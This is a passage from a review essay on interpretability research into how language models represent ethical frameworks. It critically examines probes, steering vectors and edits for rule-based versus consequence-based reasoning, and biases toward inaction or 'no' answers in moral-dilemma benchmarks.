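| Consequences | Acceptable | −60 | −0.64 | +0.92 |
| Consequences | Unacceptable | −60 | −1.38 | +1.21 |

In the main shifts, answers to rule questions became more permissive and answers to consequence questions less so, but Shi added the direction for rule questions and subtracted it for consequence questions. In all four cells, adding the direction shifted answers toward approval and subtracting it shifted them toward disapproval, as would happen if the direction represented approval in general. Shi acknowledges that a dose of +60 raises the logit difference in every cell, and attributes this to a habit, learned in training, of associating rule questions with permissive answers.

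For rule questions, the layer comparison contradicts the main results, even though both give figures for layer 10 of Qwen at the same dose. The paper also gives an average shift of +2.24 at a dose of +60 for questions whose right answer is "acceptable", but the two matching cells in the layer comparison average −0.08. In addition, the paper says a positive dose pushes the model toward consequences, but its explanation of the permissive effect only makes sense if a positive dose pushes toward rules. The sign of the effect on rule questions is therefore uncertain.

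The best evidence that the effect depends on the question comes from the layer comparison, which relies on the disputed figures. Among questions with the right answer "acceptable", the shift was 1.9 to 2.9 points lower for rule questions than for consequence questions at every layer from 6 to 15. A uniform push toward approval wouldn't produce that gap.

At a dose of 40, the style direction moved the logit difference by an average of 1.72 in absolute value, compared with 0.78 and 0.64 for two random vectors. The style direction clearly has more effect than a random vector, but these controls don't rule out that it works through the general approval direction that Liga and colleagues found. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, also point out that Shi attributes the effect to the framing without using a competing framing as a control.

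Adding the answer direction also had an odd effect. It raised the logit difference by 1.11 for rule questions whose right answer was "acceptable" but lowered it by 0.41 for the matching consequence questions. If the direction represented acceptability, adding it should have raised the logit difference for both kinds of question.

Steering along the style direction raised Qwen's score on the 240 test questions from 147 right answers (61.3%) to 156 (65.0%). Eight of the nine extra right answers came from the 60 consequence questions where the right answer was "acceptable", on which Qwen went from 11 right to 19. Before steering, Qwen was strongly inclined to disapprove, giving "acceptable" a probability below 10% on 59% of the questions, so almost any push toward approval would have corrected some of its errors.

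As further support for treating the directions as meaningful and independent, Shi reports that rewriting consequence questions as rule questions shifted the verdict about as much as steering did. But the shift was similar in size for the style direction and the answer direction, so it doesn't single out style.

The other argument concerns the order in which the two directions are applied. Shi applied the style direction at layer 5 and the answer direction at layer 10, then swapped them. The swap changed the verdict by 0.72, compared with an average of 0.92 for 100 random pairs of directions. The paper reports p < 0.0001 for this difference, but swapping changed the verdict by 0.72 or less for about 8 of the 100 random pairs, so the appropriate p-value is about 0.08.

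Removing the directions had almost no selective effect, and Shi does not claim that the model needs them.

### When the rule and the consequences conflict

For ten further scenarios, Shi wrote a rule question and a consequence question with opposite right answers. In one scenario, a doctor has a single dose of a rare drug and two patients who need it: a 10-year-old child and a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list. Both questions ask whether giving the drug to the older patient is acceptable. The rule question states that the doctor must follow the list, so the right answer is yes. The consequence question states that treating the child would save about 60 more years of life, so the right answer is no.

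Before steering, Qwen answered 4 of the 10 rule questions and 8 of the 10 consequence questions correctly. At a dose of +60, it answered 7 rule questions correctly, and its answers to the consequence questions did not change. Shi argues that a general push toward "acceptable" would have changed answers to both kinds of question.

A general push toward approval could correct answers to rule questions without making answers to consequence questions worse. If the other pairs resemble the doctor's, Qwen's wrong answers to rule questions were "unacceptable", and the push would correct some of them. Its right answers to consequence questions were also "unacceptable", but they would not change if the model was confident enough. The average shift on those questions was +2.61, which would reverse a logit difference of −1 but leave one of −5 well below zero. Shi also mentions this ceiling effect. Pairs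 where the rule forbids the act and the consequences favour it would separate the two explanations, because a push toward approval would make answers to the rule questions worse.

The numbers are also very small. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as three changes out of ten against none out of ten about one time in five (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.21). And the questions include the reason for the right answer, so a model that has just read that the doctor must follow the list can answer "acceptable" without weighing anything.

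### New wording

These 20 questions belong to a set of 32 that Shi wrote by hand to see whether the style probe works on unfamiliar phrasing. The probe had classified every question in the ordinary test set correctly. On the new set it got 19 out of 32, or 0.594. The probability of doing at least that well by guessing is

P(19 or more) = [C(32,19) + C(32,20) + … + C(32,32)] / 2³² = 809,785,133 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.19,

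where C(32,k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from 32. A coin would match the probe almost one time in five, so its score is not distinguishable from chance.

A hand-made list of keywords, used without a language model, got 24 of 32 right (0.750). Guessing would do at least that well only about 0.35% of the time. Most of the new questions therefore still contained obvious signs of their kind, and the probe missed many of them. This suggests that the style direction depends heavily on the wording of the original templates.

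Shi stresses that the probe did better than classifiers trained on word counts. Its lead over the best of them was three questions, or 0.094, rather than the 0.156 Shi reports. The best classifier used single words and got 16 questions right. The 0.156 figure is the probe's lead over the classifier that used pairs of words, which got 14 right.

Leaving out one source of scenarios at a time gave a similar result. Shi counted two parts of ETHICS as separate sources, for a total of four, then trained the probe on three and tested it on 60 questions from the fourth. Accuracy was at least 0.90 on three of the sources but only 0.517 on ETHICS deontology, where both kinds of question open with "Given that" and someone's excuse for not doing something, such as not folding the towels. Shi attributes the low accuracy to this shared opening, which implies that on the other sources the probe relied on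 how the questions began.

The endings may also be part of the problem. In the rule version, the question is whether the excuse justifies setting the moral rule aside. In the consequence version, it is whether the circumstances make the action acceptable "despite the general prohibition", with no mention of effects on anyone. Even a probe that detected talk of consequences could therefore have failed here.

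Shi notes in the direction's favour that its cosine similarity with the version trained on all four sources was still 0.835. However, the two versions share three of the four sources, so they would probably be similar whatever they detected. The proportions of rule and consequence questions also vary between sources, which means a probe could learn part of the distinction by recognising which source a scenario came from.

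### A way of being asked

Shi claims only that models are sensitive to a style of moral question, and avoids naming the directions after moral theories. Deontology judges acts by duties and rules, and utilitarianism by the total welfare they produce. Both theories involve commitments that the questions don't test, such as whether everyone could follow the same rule, or how to add up welfare across people. A model whose hidden states separate the two sets of questions has distinguished "two ways of being asked", in Shi's words, but has not adopted a theory.

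There is also no sign that the style direction is related to how a model reasons when the question leaves the choice open. On neutral prompts, the correlation between the style score and the kind of reasoning the model produced was −0.056 (p = 0.79). Those figures imply a sample of only about 25 prompts, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship.

A more informative experiment would keep the question fixed and use stories in which the rule and the outcome conflict. For example, Mara lies to a gunman about where Tom is hiding, which breaks a rule but saves a life, and the model is asked "Did Mara act wrongly?" If the style score predicted which models condemn the lie, or in which stories they do, it would have some connection with how a model judges. Shi's experiment can't reveal such a connection, because the question always specifies which consideration to apply.

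### Five frameworks, five kinds of question

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, did name their probes after theories. They used the five parts of ETHICS, each of which stands for an ethical framework, and six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their prompts don't mention the frameworks, but each framework has its own question:

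| Framework | Question in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Deontology | Should this scenario occur? (after an excuse) |
| Utilitarianism | Which is preferable? (of two situations) |
| Virtue | Does this behavior reflect this trait? |
| Justice | Is this scenario just? |
| Commonsense | Is this morally acceptable? |

Each framework has its own probe, trained to predict the right answer, A or B, from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The deontology probe therefore predicts the right answers to one set of questions rather than detecting deontological reasoning.

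In Llama-3.3-70B, these probes reached 95% accuracy on virtue and 84% on utilitarianism. Shi's probe for the right answer scored 100% in a Qwen model a tenth of the size, on questions drawn partly from ETHICS. That is suspiciously high, especially as the model's own answers were right only 61% of the time. The texts may contain cues to the right answer, and Shi reports word-count baselines only for the style probe.

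To see what the frameworks have in common, Xu and colleagues tested each probe on the other frameworks' questions, using a layer 65% of the way through the model. In Llama-3.3-70B, the deontology probe transferred partially to virtue (0.67 accuracy), while the commonsense probe scored 0.51 on justice, no better than guessing. The probes' predictions had high confidence scores even where they failed. The pattern varied between models. Virtue was isolated from the other frameworks in both Qwen models, and in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model the commonsense probe failed on every other framework.

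Xu and colleagues conclude that models don't reduce ethics to one dimension of good and bad, because probes would then transfer equally well between all the tasks. But the questions differ in ways that would make transfer uneven even in a model with only one such dimension. In a virtue question, the model judges whether a trait fits a behaviour, and "cruel" fits mocking a crying child. In a utilitarian question, it picks the better of two situations, so the right letter depends on their order. A probe that detected only good and bad would fail at both tasks. The failure of probes to transfer between commonsense and justice is better evidence, since both tasks call for approval or disapproval, but their scenarios and wording differ too.

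*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* (2026) describes an arrangement between full separation and a single dimension. In 13 models, each of six ethical frameworks had a distinguishable direction, but all the directions lay within a small shared space related to endorsement, and one could substitute for another when researchers intervened. If so, a probe could tell the frameworks apart even though the model doesn't use them separately.

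### What disagreement between probes predicts

If a model did hold separate judgments based on duty and on welfare, its answers might become unstable when the two conflict. Xu and colleagues measured this with a conflict score,

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u), with c = 2|p − 0.5|,

where p_d and p_u are the probabilities from the deontology and utilitarianism probes and c is each probe's confidence. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, and C = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the second probability is 0.5, that probe has no confidence and C is 0.

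The researchers took scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of this score and had the model answer each one ten times. They measured instability as entropy, which is 0 when all ten answers agree and 1 when they split evenly between A and B. The correlation between conflict and entropy was 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Conflict thus accounts for 8% to 13% of the variation in entropy, and leaving out the middle half of the scenarios probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is. The score also may not measure a conflict between theories. At least one of the two probes is always applied to a kind of question it wasn't trained on, where its outputs tend to be confident and are often wrong. A hard or ambiguous scenario could cause both disagreement between the probes and unstable answers, and Xu and colleagues say they did not control for difficulty.

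The researchers' own later checks are more damaging. When they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the two versions correlated only weakly. When they steered the models along the probes' directions, the models' preference for A or B changed, but their answers to the moral questions did not become more accurate. Both results would be expected if the probes had partly learned the form of the task, including which answer letter came next, rather than its moral content. The researchers conclude that the probes depend partly on surface features of the benchmark's templates.

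The same problem affects other work that takes its frameworks from ETHICS. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) used ETHICS to look for attention heads related to each theory. For deontology, they asked whether an action is "morally acceptable from a deontological perspective", and for utilitarianism, they asked which of two situations is more pleasant "from a utilitarian perspective". A head that predicts the right answers to only one of these questions might be sensitive to the theory, but it might equally be sensitive to the theory's name, or to the difference between assessing one action and comparing two situations.

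### Where in the network?

The layers where frameworks are easiest to decode also differ between studies of different models. Shi's style direction was clearest between 34% and 47% of the way through the three models. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had two larger models reason about moral scenarios in four written steps. Another model divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks for each step, and the study tested whether probes could predict this division from the hidden state at the step's last token.

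The probes did best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen2.5-72B, though 26 layers in Llama and 14 in Qwen did almost as well. At the best layers, the probes' error was 22% lower in Llama and 17% lower in Qwen than that of a baseline whose only input was which of the four steps it was predicting. Like the probes for intention and foreknowledge, these could be detecting words in the model's own written reasoning, such as "duty" or "the greatest benefit".

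## Do steering vectors named after ethical theories control those theories?

A model may not use ethical frameworks separately even when a probe can tell them apart, so testing whether it does requires an intervention. Researchers usually judge a steering vector by comparing its effect with no steering and with random vectors, as Shi did for the rule and consequence directions. Xu and Sun argue that neither comparison can show that a vector named after a theory works through that theory. They instead compared each theory's vector with the rival theory's, and the two had nearly the same effect on the models' answers.

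### Why beating a random vector is not enough

The two theories are Immanuel Kant's version of deontology, which appeals to rules, and act utilitarianism, which appeals to welfare. They often reach the same verdict, though they disagree when a lie would save a life. Both a Kantian and a utilitarian would usually refuse to deceive a friend, the Kantian because deception treats the friend merely as a means, and the utilitarian because the lie would reduce overall welfare. The difference therefore shows mainly in the reasons an answer gives, and a vector for Kantian deontology ought to change those reasons.

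The researchers made such a vector by averaging the difference between the hidden states at the end of two prompts. The first prompt was a request for a decision and a short explanation, and the second added an instruction to apply Kantian deontology. The vector therefore contains both the difference made by requesting any ethical theory and the difference made by requesting Kant's in particular, while a random vector contains neither.

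Suppose the Kantian vector raises an answer's score for Kantian reasoning by 0.32, and the utilitarian vector raises the same score by 0.30 because both vectors push the model to apply some ethical theory. Only 0.02 of the Kantian vector's effect is then specific to Kant. Comparing it with a random vector that doesn't change the score would not reveal this. Subtracting the utilitarian vector's effect removes whatever the two vectors have in common, provided the common part is equally strong in both.

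Xu and Sun call this the competing-target test. Earlier checks on side effects measure something different. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026), for example, tests one intervention at a time and finds that steering mostly leaves fluency and related behaviours unchanged until the kind of input changes. A vector that made answers both more Kantian and more utilitarian could pass such a check, because the check doesn't compare it with the rival vector.

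### Scoring each answer for both theories

Xu and Sun used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. They built the vectors from 64 published moral dilemmas and tested them on eight others. They added each vector at layer 20 of 32, at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generated. They tried two alternatives to averaging the differences, which gave almost the same directions.

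Another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every answer twice, once for Kantian and once for utilitarian reasoning. For each theory it gave 0, 1 or 2 points for the standard the answer used, for how the answer applied that standard to the situation, and for how well the standard supported the conclusion. Dividing the total by six gives a score between 0 and 1. Naming a theory earns no credit for applying it, and neither does agreeing with its verdict. The specificity of a pair of vectors is

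specificity for Kant = Kantian score with the Kantian vector − Kantian score with the utilitarian vector,

specificity for utilitarianism = utilitarian score with the utilitarian vector − utilitarian score with the Kantian vector.

The test averages the two specificities so that a stronger vector isn't mistaken for a more specific one. If the Kantian vector raised both scores by 0.3 and the utilitarian vector raised both by 0.2, the specificities would be +0.1 and −0.1, and the average would correctly be 0.

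A small average might also come from having too few dilemmas to detect a difference. The researchers therefore chose a margin in advance, the smallest gain they would count as useful. They set it at 1/12 (about 0.083), or half a point on the six-point scale. They treat a pair as lacking useful specificity only if the upper end of its confidence interval is below this margin.

Prompts are the positive control. If telling a model to reason like a Kantian didn't separate the two scores, the scoring would be at fault. The table shows how far prompts separated the scores, on the same scale as specificity, and the results for the vectors.

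| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the theory | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Prompt also defines it | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Vectors: highest upper bound on specificity | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Identical answers from the two vectors, lower dose | 20% | 19% | 59% |
| Identical answers from the two vectors, higher dose | 5% | 8% | 31% |

Prompts separated the theories' scores by about 0.75 to 1 point, close to the maximum. The vectors moved both scores similarly, and the separation was below the margin for all 18 combinations of model, dose and method. It was also below the margin on 24 further dilemmas, using the main version of the vectors at the higher dose.

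In one dilemma, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can follow the school's policy or fabricate evidence. Without steering, OLMo-3 chose the policy and scored 0.83 for both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, because its answer mentioned due process as well as harm to an innocent student. When instructed to apply Kantian deontology, it made the same choice but scored 1.00 for Kantian reasoning and 0.00 for utilitarian. With either steering vector, its answer barely changed and it again scored 0.83 for both.

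The identical answers are useful evidence because they don't depend on the scoring model, since no evaluator can find a difference between two copies of the same text. In Llama and OLMo-3, nearly all of these answers differed from the unsteered one, so both vectors had changed the model's wording in the same way. In Qwen, most of them matched the unsteered answer, which suggests that the vectors were too weak to have an effect.

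### A large shared part and a small specific part

The geometry of the vectors helps explain these results. Any two vectors can be split into a shared part s and a specific part d:

Kantian vector = s + d, utilitarian vector = s − d,

where s is half their sum and d is half their difference. If both vectors have length 1, s and d are perpendicular and their squared lengths add up to 1. Suppose d has a length of 1/4. Its squared length is 1/16, so it carries about 6% of each vector's squared length and s carries the other 94%. The cosine between the two vectors is then

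cos = |s|² − |d|² = 15/16 − 1/16 = 0.875,

an angle of about 29 degrees. In two dimensions, the Kantian vector would be (0.97, 0.25) and the utilitarian vector (0.97, −0.25).

These figures are close to the measured ones. The average cosine was 0.90 in Llama and Qwen and 0.85 in OLMo-3, and the specific part carried 5% to 8% of the squared length. If only the second number decided which theory an answer used, steering by a length of 1 along the Kantian vector would move that number toward Kant by 0.25, whereas steering by the same length along d alone would move it by 1.

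A probe could still distinguish these vectors perfectly using the second number. A high cosine similarity also doesn't prove that they have the same effect, since later layers might be very sensitive to that number. The scores and the identical answers therefore matter more than the geometry.

To find out what the shared part represents, Xu and Sun compared it with the shifts caused by an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework and by an irrelevant paragraph of similar length. At every layer, it was closer to the shift caused by the instruction. Vectors for virtue ethics and two theories based on agreements between people also contained the shared part. Vectors for an economic and a legal perspective largely contained it too, and the part those two shared had a cosine of about 0.7 with the ethical one. The shared part therefore seems to represent a request to apply some framework,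 ethical or not.

That request may favour one theory over the other. Steering with s alone moved answers toward Kantian reasoning in all three models, by a seventh to a third of what a prompt achieves. Random vectors of the same length also did this, by about a tenth, and s was clearly stronger only in OLMo-3. A utilitarian vector contains s, so steering with it can make an answer more Kantian overall.

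### Optimism, pessimism and stronger doses

If steering could never separate two competing targets, the failure would tell us little about ethics. The researchers therefore made vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. The cosine between the two vectors was only 0.2 to 0.5. They steered with each vector at its natural length, which is the size of the average shift the instruction itself produces at that layer, and at twice that length. The table gives the average specificity for tones and theories at both strengths.

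| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theories, natural length | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Theories, twice the length | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Tones, natural length | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Tones, twice the length | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

At twice its natural length, each tone vector pushed answers toward its own tone, and specificity was well above 1/12 in every model. The method can therefore separate two targets when their vectors have less in common.

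The contrast between theory and tone vectors is less clear at their natural length. The tone vectors came from prompts that only named the tone, while the theory vectors in the table came from prompts that also defined the theory. Theory vectors made from names alone had specificities of 0.03, 0.12 and 0.08, not far below the 0.05, 0.17 and 0.11 for tones. Xu and Sun give no result for these name-only theory vectors at twice their natural length. But in OLMo-3, where the name-only pair passed the margin, both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian one by more, whereas the tone vectors moved answers in opposite directions.

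The results at these stronger doses also reveal a weakness in the main experiment, where the higher dose was only a sixth to a half of the natural length. On the four dilemmas used for tuning, three settings raised the score for their own theory by about 0.1. On the eight test dilemmas, all three lowered it slightly. Two vectors that barely affect the scores will pass any equivalence test, so the 18 results below the margin are weaker evidence than they appear.

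At the natural length and above, the theory vectors have larger effects, but the results are less certain. Only Llama's pair at the natural length was clearly below 1/12. OLMo-3's pair at twice that length was above it, but with a loss of coherence or accuracy, and the other four results in the table were inconclusive. "Interchangeable" therefore best describes the vectors at weak doses. At stronger doses, the safer conclusion is that they induce the named theory far less well than a prompt does, since even the best pair in the table achieved only about a sixth of the prompt's effect.

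### Why a prompt does more than a vector

Steering with only the theory-specific part should avoid the problem, because subtracting one theory's vector from the other's cancels the request they share. At its natural length, this difference vector recovered about a tenth of the separation that prompts produce, no more than a random vector as long as the original theory vectors. At four times its natural length, it recovered 19% to 43%, compared with at most 13% for a random vector of similar length. So a direction that moves answers from one theory toward the other does seem to exist, but it must be amplified strongly to have much effect.

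In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues also built their vector from a direct contrast between deontology and consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. The vector shifted moral reasoning in the predicted direction in Mistral-7B but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. So even a vector that omits the shared request may fail in some models.

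Xu and Sun also ruled out the possibility that their vectors were just poorly computed. They copied the last prompt token's hidden state at every layer from a run with the Kantian or utilitarian instruction into a run with the neutral instruction. The patched model necessarily gave the same probabilities for its first word as the instructed model. But the scores in the full answers differed by at most 0.02 between the Kantian and utilitarian patches, and in some cases the answers were identical.

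These edits probably fail because the instruction doesn't act only through the last token. As the model writes its answer, each new token can attend to the words of the instruction, and in the patched run those words are still neutral. Information about who did what to whom can similarly stay at the names and verbs until it is needed to answer a question. An edit at a single position may therefore fail to impose a theory even if the model represents that theory well, so these failures don't show that the model lacks a separate representation of Kantian reasoning.

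### Editing the points where the theories branch

Yuan and colleagues report much stronger control with a different method. They worked with three older chat models and edited most of the layers in Llama-2. In each layer, they looked for what they call a branch point, where the two theories share attention heads but use different feed-forward units.

They first found heads whose output predicted the right answers to both the deontology and the utilitarianism questions in ETHICS. They then identified feed-forward units whose weights point toward the model's output vector for the word "deontology" or "utilitarianism". To steer toward utilitarianism, they left the shared heads in place but blocked their signal to the units linked only to deontology, while everything else in the layer ran as before.

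The table shows how likely each model was then to name utilitarianism rather than deontology as the basis for its verdict, averaged over 495 everyday conflicts from Reddit.

| | Unsteered | Toward utilitarianism | Toward deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 62% | 84% | 20% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 58% | 89% | 16% |

The edit worked in both directions in Llama-2 and Yi. In Vicuna, steering toward utilitarianism made the model less likely to name it, so something other than the intended theory must cause part of the effect there.

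A second stage sets the balance between the theories. From the hidden states of the edited models, Yuan and colleagues extracted one direction u for utilitarianism and another, d, for deontology, using a method that discounts the variation the two have in common. They then made the smallest change to the hidden state h that satisfies

k(d·h − u·h) = log(weight on deontology / weight on utilitarianism),

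where k is a scaling constant. Take u = (1, 0), d = (0, 1), k = 1 and a hidden state of (3, 1). Equal weights make the right-hand side 0, so the two numbers must match, and the smallest change that achieves this moves the state to (2, 2). In Llama-2, the average probability of naming utilitarianism stayed within 5 percentage points of the chosen weight at all 11 settings from 0% to 100%.

The calibration is impressive, but it applies to a narrow quantity. The prompt requires the model to begin its reason with "From a" and the name of one of the two theories, and the score compares the probabilities of the two names at that point. The researchers had also chosen the feed-forward units because they pointed toward those same two words. An edit that changed which name the model wrote, without changing how it reasoned, could produce the whole result.

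People also read 100 answers from each of two models and judged that the reason fitted the named theory in 81% of Llama-2's answers and 85% of Vicuna's. However, they saw the name before they judged, and one reason can fit both theories, as in OLMo-3's answer about the cheating student. The check would be much stronger if readers could identify the theory with the name hidden.

In the other check, Llama-2 had to choose between the principles of never violating rights or duties and of maximising welfare, with neither theory named. As the weight on utilitarianism rose from 0% to 100%, so did the share of answers that chose welfare. But duty was always option A and welfare option B, so a shift toward the letter B, like the one Xu and colleagues caused by steering along their framework probes, could produce the same result. Repeating the test with the letters swapped would be an easy way to distinguish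 a preference for welfare from a preference for B.

### Separate directions that can stand in for one another

The workshop study *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* covers a much wider range of models than either of these, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The directions it found for the frameworks were distinct but lay in a small shared subspace. One direction could substitute for another, though how well depended on the target.

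Steering vectors can point in different directions and still have interchangeable effects. In the two-number example, (0.97, 0.25) and (0.97, −0.25) are easy to tell apart, but any later computation that depends mainly on the first number will respond to both in much the same way. This also happens outside ethics. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits in two models and found that many vectors with different directions produced the same behaviour.

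The studies disagree more about what the shared part is. The workshop study relates it to endorsement, which resembles the approval direction that Liga and colleagues found behind every kind of verdict. Xu and Sun interpret it as a general request to apply a framework. Both could be right, because the shared part depends on how researchers build the vectors. Xu and Sun describe closely related work on eleven models, in which the directions came from contrasting one framework with another. A general request for a framework should mostly cancel out in such a contrast, so something else probably let those directions substitute for one another.

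The workshop study also reports that steering changes how strongly a model endorses an act about as much as it changes which framework the answer emphasises. The steered answers still draw on several frameworks. Xu and Sun would have missed the change in endorsement because their scoring ignores whether the answer approves of the act. The shared subspace is already present in base models. Fine-tuning on example answers reshapes it, but later preference training does not, which matches how the moral subspace changed during OLMo-3's training.

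The apparent conflict with Yuan and colleagues arises mostly because the two studies measure different things. Yuan and colleagues control which theory a model names, while Xu and Sun measure which theory the model applies in its reasons. The methods also differ. Xu and Sun tested a direction between the two theories, but mainly at one layer and without the branch-point edits, so they have not shown that those edits fail. Adding ordinary theory vectors at three layers at once worked no better than adding a stronger vector at one layer. Scoring the branch-point answers for both kinds of reasoning, with the theories' names removed from the prompt, would show whether the model's reasons change along with the theory it names.

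### Reasons are not verdicts

The evidence against theory vectors comes from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate the theories better. Xu and Sun tested most of their edits on only eight dilemmas, and used the other 24 only for the main vectors at the higher dose. The scoring is also uncertain. A second evaluator, Claude Opus 4.6, assigned the same categories to the pairs it scored in the main experiment, but its Kantian scores correlated with the first evaluator's at only 0.22 to 0.34. Their utilitarian scores correlated better, at 0.43 to 0.68. Perhaps talk of welfare is easier to recognise than an argument from universal rules, which an answer can make without Kant's vocabulary.

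None of these measures shows what the verdict depends on. When OLMo-3 followed the Kantian instruction, it made the same choice about the cheating student as before but defended it in different terms. A vector that reliably produced Kantian reasons might also change only the explanation in Mara's case. The model would then condemn the poisoning for treating Tom as a mere means, even though only his death had affected its verdict. To detect this, researchers would need to use dilemmas on which the theories disagree, such as whether to lie to a gunman to save Tom's life, and record whether the model's decision changed as well as its explanation.

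## Has any intervention changed a choice between acting and letting happen?

A model that won't sacrifice one person to save five has chosen to let the five die rather than act. Researchers have edited a model's hidden states to make it choose the rule-breaking option in moral dilemmas more or less often, and that option often means acting. But no published study appears to have changed a choice by altering how a model represents the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Even measuring a preference for inaction is hard, because a model that seems to have one may just prefer the word "no".

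### Inaction or the word "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models' moral advice with people's choices. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes their four studies. In the first, 285 people in the United States and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1) answered 13 moral dilemmas. The models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. A reluctance to break rules therefore doesn't fully explain the bias, although the two are hard to tell apart in cases like the trolley problem, where acting also breaks the rule against killing.

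When the researchers reworded the dilemmas, they found that models also tended to answer "no" however the question was put. An earlier abstract by Cheung, Maier and Lieder lists GPT-4o as an exception. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call rather than help. A model that favours inaction should answer "no" to leaving and "yes" to staying. If a model answers "no" to both, whether the roommate gets help depends on the wording.

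Both biases also appeared in everyday conflicts taken from Reddit, where people showed neither. In the final study, the chat version of Llama 3.1 had strong biases, but the base version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on people's answers to questions in psychology experiments, did not. The base model might look unbiased only because it answers such questions poorly, as may have happened with the ratings of intention. That explanation is less plausible for Centaur, given that training. Chat training is therefore a likely source of the biases.

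*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier models were similarly biased toward answering "no", whether "no" expressed agreement or disagreement. In English, rewording a neutral A-or-B question as a yes-or-no question increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

Some newer models lean the other way, towards affirming whatever they are asked, and a yes-or-no test can miss this. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias on Huang's yes-or-no questions (−0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1), but a strong bias towards affirming when the answers had neutral labels such as A and B (+0.42). Such biases have most effect when a model is close to undecided. A steering vector that slightly favours one answer could therefore reverse a model's answers to many close dilemmas without changing how it weighs the considerations in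 them.

### When a model answers "no" to both versions

*OMIT the Action* uses a stricter measure, which counts only cases where a model advises inaction in both of two mirrored versions of a dilemma. In one dilemma, you have hit a deer with your car, and it is badly injured and suffering. A friend who knows how to kill it humanely is with you. In the action version, the friend is waiting for your word, and the question is whether you will have the friend kill the deer. In the omission version, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether you will stop the friend. If a model answers "no" to both, the deer goes on suffering in the first version and dies quickly in the second, so the model's answers don't reflect a preference about what happens to the deer.

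However, "no" means inaction in both versions, so this measure can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". The table adds two questions that would distinguish them, "Will you leave the friend waiting?" and "Will you let the friend go ahead?"

| Situation | Question | Prefers inaction | Prefers "no" | Wants the deer killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friend is waiting | Will you have the friend kill the deer? | No | No | Yes |
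| The friend is waiting | Will you leave the friend waiting? | Yes | No | No |
| The friend is about to kill it | Will you stop the friend? | No | No | No |
| The friend is about to kill it | Will you let the friend go ahead? | Yes | No | Yes |

The benchmark has 218 such pairs. The next table gives results for the eight main models. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows how often a model would answer "no" twice if its two answers were unrelated.

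| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome in both | "No" to both if answers were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 5% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% | 51% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30% | 5% | 66% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% | 8% | 64% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17% | 1% | 82% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 84% | 28% |
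| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% | 17% |

Llama-3.1-8B, for example, answered "no" to 72% of questions (49% plus half of 46%). If it said "no" equally often in both versions, and its answers were unrelated, it would say "no" twice in 0.72 × 0.72 = 52% of pairs. It actually did so in 49%, which is barely lower, so a stable preference about the outcome seems to have had little influence on its answers. Llama-3.1-70B said "no" to 53% of questions but did so twice in only 11% of pairs, well below the 28% expected by chance, so its answers mostly follow the outcome.

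These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers kept only dilemmas on which simulated followers of five ethical theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The average rate of answering "no" twice was 30% on those dilemmas, compared with 17% on a random sample of all valid dilemmas. The bias persists in more recent models, with rates of 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Grok 4.3.

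Changes to the prompt had large effects. Asking the models to think step by step cut the average rate of answering "no" twice from 30% to 14%, but it also raised the rate of answering "yes" twice from 6% to 14%. In Gemma-3-12B, double "no" answers fell from 55% to 10% while double "yes" answers rose from 1% to 23%. Asking models to imagine the mirrored version before they answered made the bias toward "no" worse, and Llama-3.1-8B then said "no" twice in 96% of pairs. An intervention on hidden states could similarly replace one bias with the other, so a fall in "no" answers alone would not show that a model had started to weigh outcomes.

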